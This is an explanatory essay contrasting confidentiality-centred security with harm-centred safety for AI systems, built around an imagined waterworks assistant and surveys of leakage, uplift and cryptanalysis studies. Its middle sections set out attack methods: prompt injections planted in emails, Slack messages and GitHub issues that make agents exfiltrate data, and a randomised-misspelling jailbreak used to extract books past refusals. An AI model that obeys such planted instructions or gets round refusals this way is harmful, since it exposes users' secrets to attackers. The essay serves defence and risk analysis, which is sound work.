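# Protecting data and preventing harm: confidentiality-centred security and harm-centred safety for AI systems

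## Two questions about a dangerous system: what can leak, and what can it do?

People who try to prevent damage from artificial intelligence tend to frame the problem in one of two ways. A confidentiality-centred framing treats AI risk mainly as the disclosure of protected information to unauthorised people or processes. A harm-centred framing treats it mainly as damage to people, property, the environment or society, whatever the cause. Both framings have long histories outside AI, the first in information security and the second in the safety engineering of refineries, chemical plants and waterworks.

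### An assistant at a waterworks

Suppose that a town waterworks installs an AI assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to respond in ordinary language. The assistant can read the plant's manuals, network diagrams, maintenance logs and alarm logic. It can also change how much chlorine the pumps add to the water. Nothing in this example requires unusual technology.

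An AI system in an industrial plant could leak engineering configuration data, which covers network diagrams, asset inventories, schematics, logic diagrams and safety-related information. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, advises plant owners to give priority to protecting this data. Such documents stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and flow readings go out of date quickly, but if a vendor trains a model on them, they can persist inside it in statistical form and may reveal trade secrets or patterns of activity. At the waterworks, an outsider might get the assistant to reveal a diagram, or the vendor's cloud service might keep copies of everything the assistant reads.

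Too much chlorine can make people ill, as can germs that reach the tap when there is too little. The assistant could cause either problem by misreading a unit, relying on a broken sensor or inventing a figure. Because language models can invent figures, CISA and its partners write that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. The imaginary waterworks ignores that advice. It is also unusual, since plants that use language models typically keep them on the business network, away from the pumps. In the same guidance, however, CISA and its partners expect vendors to sell devices with more and more built-in AI for modifying control, so systems like this one may soon be more common.

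Four events at the plant show how the two lists of worries come apart.

| Event | Does protected information get out? | Can someone get hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's cloud service keeps copies of the network diagrams | Yes | Not from the copying alone |
| The assistant misreads a unit and multiplies the dose by ten | No | Yes |
| A chlorine sensor sticks at a low reading and the assistant keeps raising the dose | No | Yes |
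| An intruder obtains the alarm logic and uses it to change the dose without setting off an alarm | Yes | Yes |

The intruder with the alarm logic is the best argument for guarding information first. CISA warns that a central store of operational data helps attackers plan a more precise physical effect, so a waterworks that keeps its diagrams secret also protects the people who drink the water. Secrecy does not help with the misread unit or the stuck sensor, because in those cases no information leaks and the assistant does the damage with access the plant deliberately gave it.

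### The vocabulary of security

Information security protects three properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. The definitions used for industrial plants come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the Geneva body that writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019), an IEC technical report, reproduces the definition of confidentiality from the security specification IEC TS 62443-1-1: "assurance that information is not disclosed to unauthorized individuals, processes, or devices". This definition is useful for AI because it includes processes. If the waterworks assistant reads a personnel file without permission, confidentiality has failed even if no person ever sees the contents.

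Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. In general information security, availability means timely and reliable access to information. The industrial definition that IEC reproduces instead applies to equipment, which is available if it can perform its required function under given conditions at a given moment. A dosing pump that will not start is unavailable in this sense, whatever has happened to the data.

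Confidentiality is therefore only one part of security, and in a plant it is usually the lowest-ranked part. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that plants typically put integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality, with safety overriding all of them. In office systems, the confidentiality and integrity of data matter most. NIST tells plant owners to prepare for incidents such as unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, false information on an operator's screen, and interference with safety equipment, none of which requires a leak. A stranger who alters the chlorine dose over the network has breached integrity, and the plant's security staff would treat that as their responsibility. Objecting to a framing that looks only at disclosure therefore doesn't mean objecting to security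 as a discipline.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, uses "threat" to mean an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. NIST's list of threat sources includes natural disasters and human error as well as hostile governments and disgruntled employees. "Attack" is a narrower term, which IEC uses only for a deliberate attempt by an intelligent opponent to get round a system's security.

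A threat model sets out what to protect, from whom, and by what routes an attack could come. For the waterworks assistant, a short one might list the plant's network diagrams, alarm logic and dosing command as things to protect from outsiders, a dishonest employee and perhaps someone at the vendor. An attack could come through the assistant's replies, the vendor's storage or prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document and the assistant reads and follows them against its user's interest. This threat model covers more than secrets, but it leaves out a stuck sensor, which is a fault rather than an attack.

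### The vocabulary of safety

Safety engineers start from harm. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Its volume of terminology, IEC 61508-4, defines harm to cover people who are injured or made ill, as well as damaged property and a damaged environment. This definition dates from 2010, and IEC repeats it in its technical report. A third edition of the standard reached the final-text stage in June 2026. The 2010 definition does not mention damage to society, which the harm-centred framing of AI risk includes. CISA and its partners similarly leave fairness, bias and harmful content out of their guidance for plants.

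A hazard is a potential source of harm. Hazards can be sudden, such as a fire or explosion, or slow, such as a toxic release that damages health over years. The chlorine store at the waterworks is a hazard even when nothing goes wrong, and it would be one even if nobody wanted to attack the plant.

Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. Khlaaf describes the usual method, in which an assessor rates both for each hazard and multiplies them into an index. The likelihood may be a number or a verbal grade. In one worked example, about a language model whose output treats social groups unequally, the severity is "critical" and the likelihood is "occasional", which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. At the waterworks, a smaller chlorine tank makes an accident less severe, and a hard upper limit on the dose makes one less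 likely. An engineer can choose either measure without knowing whether the accident would begin with a fault, a mistake or an intruder.

Not everyone uses these words in the same way, and IEC itself warns that "safety", "security" and "risk" have different definitions in different documents.

### Two directions of damage

Khlaaf reduces the difference between the disciplines to the direction of harm. Safety stops a system from damaging its surroundings, meaning human lives, the natural environment or other assets, while security stops the surroundings, often an adversary, from damaging the system. At the waterworks, the safety engineer asks what the plant might send into the town, and the security engineer asks what might get into the plant.

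If safety is about effects on the surroundings, a system can be unsafe while doing exactly what its designers wanted. Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. An ordinary requirement is that the car move into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. At the waterworks, "keep chlorine at the target level" is an ordinary requirement, and "never exceed this dose, whatever the sensor reads" is a safety requirement. With the stuck sensor, the assistant harms people downstream by pursuing the target.

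Real incidents can run in both directions at once. The intruder who changes the dose damages the system from outside and, through it, harms the town. Khlaaf accepts this overlap and counts a threat as one type of hazard, which has implications for which kind of assessment should contain the other. The contrast is still a useful rule of thumb because it shows which party an analysis has left out. For example, a threat model of the assistant might omit the townspeople, whom the plant exists to serve.

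### Why compare AI with industrial control?

An industrial control system is the people, hardware and software that run a physical process such as a refinery or waterworks. The definition that IEC uses lists personnel first. Most of the control happens in loops. An analyser measures the chlorine in the water, a controller (a small, rugged computer) compares the reading with a target and adjusts the pump's speed, and the analyser measures again. NIST calls this closed-loop control and distinguishes it from open-loop control, where the pump runs at an established setting, and manual mode, where people do everything. The assistant in the example needs to change only the target, and the loop then adjusts the pump.

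A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when it passes set limits. According to NIST, it typically consists of sensors, a logic solver that checks their readings against the limits, and final elements such as actuators that carry out the shutdown. Its independence matters because it should keep working when the ordinary controls fail. Older designs had no connection to the rest of the control system, while some newer ones exchange data with it or share a single device. These systems are used mostly in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. A small waterworks might use something simpler, such as a second analyser that cuts power to the pump at a fixed limit. If the assistant sets an absurd target, this cut-off stops the pump before anyone is poisoned, provided that nobody has given the assistant access to the cut-off as well.

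An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines as well as producing text. The waterworks assistant is an agent because it can change the dose. Without that permission, the same model can only advise an operator, who may notice that the figure is ten times too high. CISA and its partners stress this difference and urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice. They recommend points at which a human must step in. They also want plants to log an agent's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from the actions of a person or an ordinary machine.

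Industrial control is a fair comparison for two reasons. The simpler one is that its software acts on the physical world. NIST traces many of the differences between plant and office systems to this fact. In its summary, office systems manage data and plant systems control the physical world. A language model that only answers questions belongs with the office systems, but once it can operate pumps it belongs with the plant systems, and office priorities may no longer suit it.

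The other reason is that plants have two professions responsible for the same equipment. The IEC distinguishes a safety domain, whose staff follow the IEC 61508 standards, from a security domain, whose staff follow IEC 62443. For a long time the two groups could mostly ignore each other, since plants ran on isolated networks with specialised hardware. Then owners connected the plants to corporate networks and wireless sensors, and the IEC committee for industrial automation began to worry about how a security incident could affect a safety function. It asked whether engineers should manage the two disciplines separately, in cooperation, or as one integrated system. AI developers now face much the same question, which plants began working on some years earlier.

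The comparison is limited because a general-purpose model lacks the defined purpose and known bounds of a waterworks. A waterworks makes drinking water from a known source with known chemicals, so its engineers can go through the process step by step and write down what might go wrong. Khlaaf argues that the safety of general-purpose models is intractable to evaluate because they have too many possible uses, and so too many risks. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, from self-driving cars and assessing the risks of each intended use separately. This suits the waterworks assistant fairly well because the chemical, the dose and the operators are known. It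 helps much less with the underlying model, which the vendor may also sell to schools, law firms and chemists.

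## Confidentiality: what it protects in an AI system and why it comes first

The waterworks assistant could leak the plant's network diagrams. It also holds secrets that did not come from the plant's files, including its training data, its developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and the model runs on. The plant's operators add more whenever they type a question.

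| Secret | Who would want it | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Rival developers, authors looking for copies of their work, anyone curious about a person in the data | The model repeats it, or its behaviour shows that a record was there |
| System prompt | Competitors copying a product, attackers looking for gaps in the guardrails | A user persuades the model to repeat it |
| User conversations | Identity thieves, blackmailers, business rivals | An intruder breaks into the provider's servers, or hidden instructions make the assistant send them out |
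| Connected documents | Industrial spies, criminals planning an attack | The assistant shows them to someone without permission, or sends them out |
| Model weights | Rival developers, foreign states, criminals who want the model without its guardrails | An intruder or a dishonest employee copies the files |

System prompts seem to be the easiest of these to obtain. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an attacker tries to obtain a secret, against a fixed catalogue of 363 models. Of these, 296 (82%) leaked a secret at least once, which is different from the success rate of a single attempt. How much a leak matters depends on what the prompt contains. A few lines about tone of voice are little use to an attacker, but a password that a developer left in the prompt could open other systems.

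Leaks of connected documents tend to be more serious, and the same study lists two. In 2024 the security firm PromptArmor reported that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant pass on data from a victim's private channels. In 2025 another firm, Invariant Labs, described how a developer's AI assistant read a doctored bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub while checking open issues, then published data from the developer's private code.

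Training data is unusual because it exists in two places, the developer's original files and the model's weights, which contain some of the same text in another form. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way, whereas extraction means that the model produces the text as output. Language models memorise some of their training data, though far from all of it, and securing the original files does not protect the memorised part.

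### When does a system leak?

A system can give a secret away without ever printing it, so computer scientists define a leak by comparison. Divide what the system reads into a secret part *h* and a public part *l*, and let *O(h, l)* stand for everything that a chosen observer sees. The system is confidential for that observer if

*O(h₁, l) = O(h₂, l)* for every public input *l* and every pair of secrets *h₁* and *h₂*.

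Changing the secret must not change anything the observer can see. This property is called non-interference. Language models generate text partly at random, so for them each possible observation must be equally likely under either secret.

Suppose the waterworks manager asks the assistant to summarise the week's maintenance emails and send the summary to an outside contractor. One email contains the code for the pump-house door, which the contractor should not learn. The test involves running the assistant twice on the same emails, with only the code changed from 4711 to 9020.

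| What the assistant does | Contractor sees with code 4711 | Contractor sees with code 9020 | Confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that pump 2 needs a new seal | The report | The same report | Yes |
| Adds the door code to the report | "4711" | "9020" | No |
| Sends the report twice if the code is even | One message | Two messages | No |
| Tells the contractor to set the chlorine to 20 mg per litre, where the manual says 2 | The wrong figure | The same wrong figure | Yes |

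The definition is strict enough to rule out the double message, which shows the contractor none of the code's digits but reveals whether the code is odd or even. Few working systems aim for this standard. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It requires only that the agent's sequence of steps, held fixed, would send the same public output whatever the secret was. It doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the choice of steps, so the double message would satisfy it. Their model also excludes signals such as timing and the length of network packets. They chose the weaker property because full non-interference would in effect block any action with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that may read something secret.

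The wrong chlorine figure passes even the strict test, because the test compares two runs with each other and not with the manual, and the error appears in both. The test also covers only the observer it is applied to, so the contractor may learn nothing about the door code while the vendor's cloud service stores a copy of every email.

Useful work also usually requires some disclosure. For example, the manager's summary should change when the emails change. Costa and colleagues handle this by labelling each piece of data with a list of its permitted readers. If the engineer, the manager and the contractor may read a diagram, and the engineer, the manager and the guard may read the email with the door code, then only the engineer and the manager may read a text that draws on both. Before the assistant sends anything, a separate program checks that every recipient is on the list. *Flowsh*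 (2026), which describes a command-line environment for AI agents, uses the same rule.

### Guessing what was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be damaging even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on the records of its HIV patients, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because a model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than comparable text it wasn't trained on.

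The difference is small, and measuring it properly takes a lot of computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on text from the web. In their main experiments, they attacked each target model using 128 reference models. Some of these had been trained on the record in question and some had not, which showed how well the target should predict the record in either case. They scored the attack by the probability that it ranked a random record from the training data above a random record from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. For models that went through their training data once, as is common in large training runs, the scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699.

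That is better than guessing, but hardly a dependable way to expose anyone. Attacks work better when a model sees the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning, in which an organisation trains an existing model further on its own smaller dataset, also seems riskier. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a review of privacy risks, finds attacks on fine-tuned models "markedly more effective" than attacks on the original training data. A bank that fine-tunes a model on customer letters probably has more reason to worry about these attacks than the developer who trained the model on the web.

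Documents connected to an assistant are open to a similar attack. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who splits a document in two, asks the assistant about the first half and compares its answer with the second half. A close match suggests that the document is in the assistant's files. At the waterworks, a supplier might use this to find out whether the plant had received a particular rival bid. The attack's success varied considerably with the kind of documents stored, and Makhlouf and colleagues recommend that organisations whose assistants search the organisation's own files check for this leak first.

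### Getting the text itself out

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and, if it did, kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that sends randomly misspelt versions of the request until the model complies. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word as extracted.

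The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after trying 258 versions of the request. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. Harry Potter was an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books in copyright, most of which another model had memorised heavily according to an earlier study, and most of the experiments yielded 10% or less.

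The experiment shows that models can memorise long texts and reproduce them despite commercial guardrails. But a famous novel is public and probably appears many times in the training data, in whole or in quotation, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would reproduce a private letter. Makhlouf and colleagues came closer to answering that question by looking for email addresses and telephone numbers from the Enron emails, a collection of real company correspondence in their models' training data. Larger models revealed more of these details, and details that occurred more often in the data were revealed more often. The researchers advise developers to remove repeated personal details before training.

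### Making the assistant send it

Prompt injection doesn't depend on memorised text, because the secret is already in the assistant's context. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a scenario in which a user mentions a passport number and later asks for a summary of their latest email. The attacker wrote that email and included an instruction to send the number to a certain address. The attack succeeds if the assistant calls its email function with the correct number and address.

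The secrets were invented passport numbers, social security numbers and password-reset tokens, and the assistant could send them out through email or a shared calendar. The attacker did not know the conversation in advance, so the same text had to work across many conversations. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks produced a text that succeeded in more than 70% of 500 test conversations. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10. Shi and colleagues ran these tests on a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against injection, while the public product had additional guardrails.

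Success rates per attempt are much lower on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). These rates are not directly comparable with Google's 70%, because the contest counted every failed try, while Google's figure describes the best attack its researchers could find. The contest also included harmful actions other than leaks, and contestants had to keep the assistant's final reply from revealing the attack. Every model failed sometimes, and an assistant that reads thousands of emails a day gives an attacker many chances.

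### The case for putting confidentiality first

Organisations that use AI or are considering it rank data protection near the top of their concerns. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) lists it third among the main barriers for businesses, after a lack of skills and legal uncertainty. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* gives Eurostat's exact figures for firms with at least ten employees that had considered using AI. Of these firms, 70.31% cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using it, 53.61% cited unclear legal consequences and 52.72% cited worries about breaching data protection and privacy. The last reason covers more than leakage, since a firm can break data protection law by misusing data without disclosing it to anyone.

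Finance firms and their regulators rank confidentiality even higher. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and 73% of respondents named data privacy and protection, more than named any other risk, according to Retail Banker International. Among regulators the figure was 80%, according to Computer Weekly's *Global study reveals biggest risks of AI in finance sector*, but 70% of them also named hallucinations and unreliable outputs, which can do damage without disclosing anything. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), leaks through generative AI were the leading concern about the technology, at 34%, ahead of attackers' growing capabilities, at 29%. A year earlier, leaks were at 22% and attackers' capabilities at 47%.

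There are good reasons for these rankings, though they could also reflect habit, since companies had data protection officers long before they had chatbots. A confidential document normally has an owner and a list of people who may read it, and both can carry over to an AI system. The waterworks has no comparable list of everyone a wrong chlorine dose might hurt, or of the ways it might happen.

A breach is also a fairly definite event. Shi and colleagues could score their attacks without a panel of judges by checking whether the assistant had sent the passport number. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports a similarly clear signal in network traffic. A small open model sent data to the attacker in about 88% of 480 runs with hidden instructions on a web page, and never contacted the attacker's address in 120 runs with harmless pages. However, someone has to be watching the traffic to see this, and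 a membership inference attack looks like an ordinary series of questions.

Organisations also have a legal reason to protect data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to secure personal data and notify regulators of serious breaches, so a leak has consequences for a company even if no one misuses the data. These duties can make it harder to monitor conversations for misuse, but they also give someone in the organisation the responsibility and budget for protecting data.

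Security engineers can also offer tested controls. The idea of tracking information with labels goes back to the 1970s (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026), and Costa and colleagues built it into an AI agent called FIDES. Labels follow the data through each step, and a conventional program checks them before the agent uses a tool. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% to 16% more tasks than a simpler agent, depending on the model. The result is impressive partly because other defences do poorly against a determined attacker. When Shi and colleagues redesigned their attacks to get round eight filters and warnings, the new attacks did at least as well as the originals in 16 of 24 comparisons.

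FIDES owes this success to tracking integrity as well as confidentiality. It refuses consequential actions that untrusted text may have influenced. Costa and colleagues point out that the rule about permitted readers would not by itself stop an attacker from hijacking the agent. The rule would still limit what a hijacked agent could leak, which is useful because nobody can guarantee to block every attack.

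The strongest argument for putting confidentiality first concerns theft of a model's weights. Huang (2024), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, treats this theft chiefly as a loss of intellectual property, but it could do much more damage. A thief with the weights can run the model on private hardware, beyond the reach of the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Any misuse the developer relied on those measures to prevent immediately becomes possible. The thief also gets the training data the model has memorised, and Makhlouf and colleagues note that attackers can extract such data more reliably when they can inspect the model's internals.

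Here a failure of confidentiality comes before almost every other kind of harm. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in general terms how an attacker's breach can lead to damage in the outside world, and conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Guarding the weights is therefore an obvious place to start for a developer whose model could help someone build a weapon. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 70B, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

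## Capability uplift: harm with no secret disclosed

Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, customers can still use the model, and a few of them may want to hurt people. The model may give these customers capability uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the other means they have, such as libraries, search engines and video lessons. A clear explanation from a chatbot therefore adds little if the first page of search results is just as clear.

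### Measuring uplift

Let *p₁* be a person's chance of success with the AI system and *p₀* the chance with the best other means. Uplift is then either a difference or a ratio:

*U = p₁ − p₀* or *R = p₁ / p₀*

Suppose a man who wants to poison a town's water supply has a 2% chance of succeeding with textbooks and a search engine, and a chatbot raises that chance to 5%. The table compares this hypothetical crime with two others.

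| Imaginary crime | Chance without the AI | Chance with the AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the water | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 2.5 | 30 |
| An easier crime | 40% | 43% | 3 points | 1.08 | 30 |
| A much harder crime | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.003 points | 2.5 | 0.03 |

The same increase can sound alarming as a ratio ("two and a half times as likely") and minor as a difference ("three percentage points"), since the man will still fail 95 times in 100. Anyone estimating the damage needs the difference, *U*, because the expected number of extra successes is *U* multiplied by the number of attempts. The ratio is the same for the poisoning and the much harder crime, but the chatbot causes a thousand times as many extra successes for the poisoning.

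The ratio is still useful because nobody knows the true *p₀* for a rare crime, and researchers cannot stage the crime to measure it. Instead, they test people on a harmless substitute and hope that the ratio also holds for the real crime, though it may not. If nobody succeeds without the AI, *p₀* is zero and the ratio is undefined.

Neither measure counts people who try only because of the AI. If ten people would attempt the poisoning anyway and the chatbot encourages ten more, the expected number of successes rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

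The result also depends on what counts as the best alternative. Trials usually compare AI with an internet search. A company releasing a model might instead compare it with models already available and find hardly any uplift. This comparison is reasonable for deciding on one release, but if every company makes it, each can truthfully report a small uplift while the industry provides a large one.

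### The poisoner and the security team

Now suppose that the chatbot's provider has a security team that looks only for disclosures. The team logs nothing that day, even though the man's chance of success has more than doubled. He has a paid account, so he is an authorised user, and he has not seen the system prompt, the weights or anyone else's conversations. The chatbot's answers draw on published books and articles, which he could have read in a library. The chatbot passes the non-interference test because there is no secret to vary. No personal data has leaked either, so the provider has no data breach to report to a regulator.

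He learned from the chatbot which of several thousand pages mattered, in what order to read them, and why his last attempt had failed. Labelling the data with its permitted readers would not have prevented this, because text drawn only from public sources would also be labelled public.

### What the trials found

The largest public trial of uplift in hands-on biology found no clear effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. They received safety training but no lessons in the methods. The models came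 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the separate safety filters that screen ordinary users' conversations.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completion of the three core tasks. Four people with the models and five without completed all three. The table also gives the results for growing cells, the task on which the models seemed to help most. The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

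| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Difference | Ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 points | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points | 1.28 | 0.025 |

So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the imaginary poisoner's ratio of 2.5. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%.

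Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The group with models also got further on average, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in that group than in the other reached the step. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and on one task the models often recommended the wrong materials.

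On-screen tests have produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with language models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

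The study has weaknesses that could have inflated the result, but they probably don't explain a fourfold difference. Only the 47 participants with a technical background were randomly assigned to a group, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models. All participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online.

A more likely explanation for the gap between the two studies is that answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. A novice can know how to keep cells alive and still contaminate the dish. The studies also measured different things, and accuracy over many questions can rise sharply while the chance of finishing a long series of tasks barely changes.

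AI companies run their own uplift trials and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed "notable uplift" in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a group of eight, one more success raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, four times the difference in the poisoning example.

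All these trials used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so a null result from them is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Uplift could also grow even if the models stayed the same, because users may get better at using them. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

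### Weakening a lock that other people use

Cryptography is a harder case for the confidentiality-centred framing because an AI system can damage security without leaking anything. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when a researcher at Anthropic set the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to work on it.

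Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but nobody had shown that an attacker could find one until Claude did. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

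The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, and mostly gave the model project-management advice. Without the model, this person would presumably have had almost no chance of finding the attack in a week. A single success gives only a rough idea of the chance with the model, but the uplift was evidently large.

A confidentiality review would find nothing wrong. HAWK's design was public, Claude worked from published papers, and its user was an Anthropic employee doing an approved job. No secret keys leaked, and the attack itself could not have leaked because nobody is known to have had it before Claude worked it out. But if banks had already been using HAWK, they would have had weaker protection against forged messages than they expected.

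The second case involved more computing and less new mathematics. RSA is a widely used encryption method whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who recovers the primes can work out the private key. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found with Claude's help on September 19. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to some 1,100 GPUs running at once.

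Few people could repeat this with only a Claude account. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis works at Anthropic and had idle processors to use. Ivezic adds that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2,048-bit numbers found in many real keys. A good engineer could probably have adapted the software without AI, given more time. The uplift was mainly in speed, which a definition based on the chance of success captures only if it includes a deadline.

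Neither result harmed anyone, and both arguably did some good. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone depended on it, which Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls a sign that the evaluation process worked. The OECD's AI incident monitor nevertheless lists the findings as an "incident or hazard" in an AI-generated entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). "Hazard" seems the right word, because the ability that helped reviewers find HAWK's flaw could help a criminal find one in a system people use.

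By December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) had announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public. Although the findings did not come from stolen information, the companies are restricting access to them and not publishing their methods. The US National Security Agency did not name the affected systems either, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

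### Can dangerous knowledge count as a secret?

Someone who favours the confidentiality-centred framing could generalise from this and argue that a developer can treat any dangerous knowledge as protected information, wherever it came from, and treat a model that reveals it as leaking. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in detail.

A security adversary tries to force a particular forbidden output from the model and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a dangerous question and may piece it together from several replies that are each harmless on their own. Privacy researchers met the same problem with anonymous records. Deleting the names from a hospital's files does not hide a patient who is the only person in town with a certain age, postcode and diagnosis.

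Let *q₀* be the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation and *q₁* the confidence afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

*q₁ × log(q₁ / q₀)*

The logarithm measures how much the conversation changed the adversary's belief, but only as the ratio of the probability afterwards to the probability before. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 would score the same as going from 0.001 to 0.009, although only the first adversary ends up confident of the answer. Multiplying by *q₁*, the probability after the conversation, corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first case then scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

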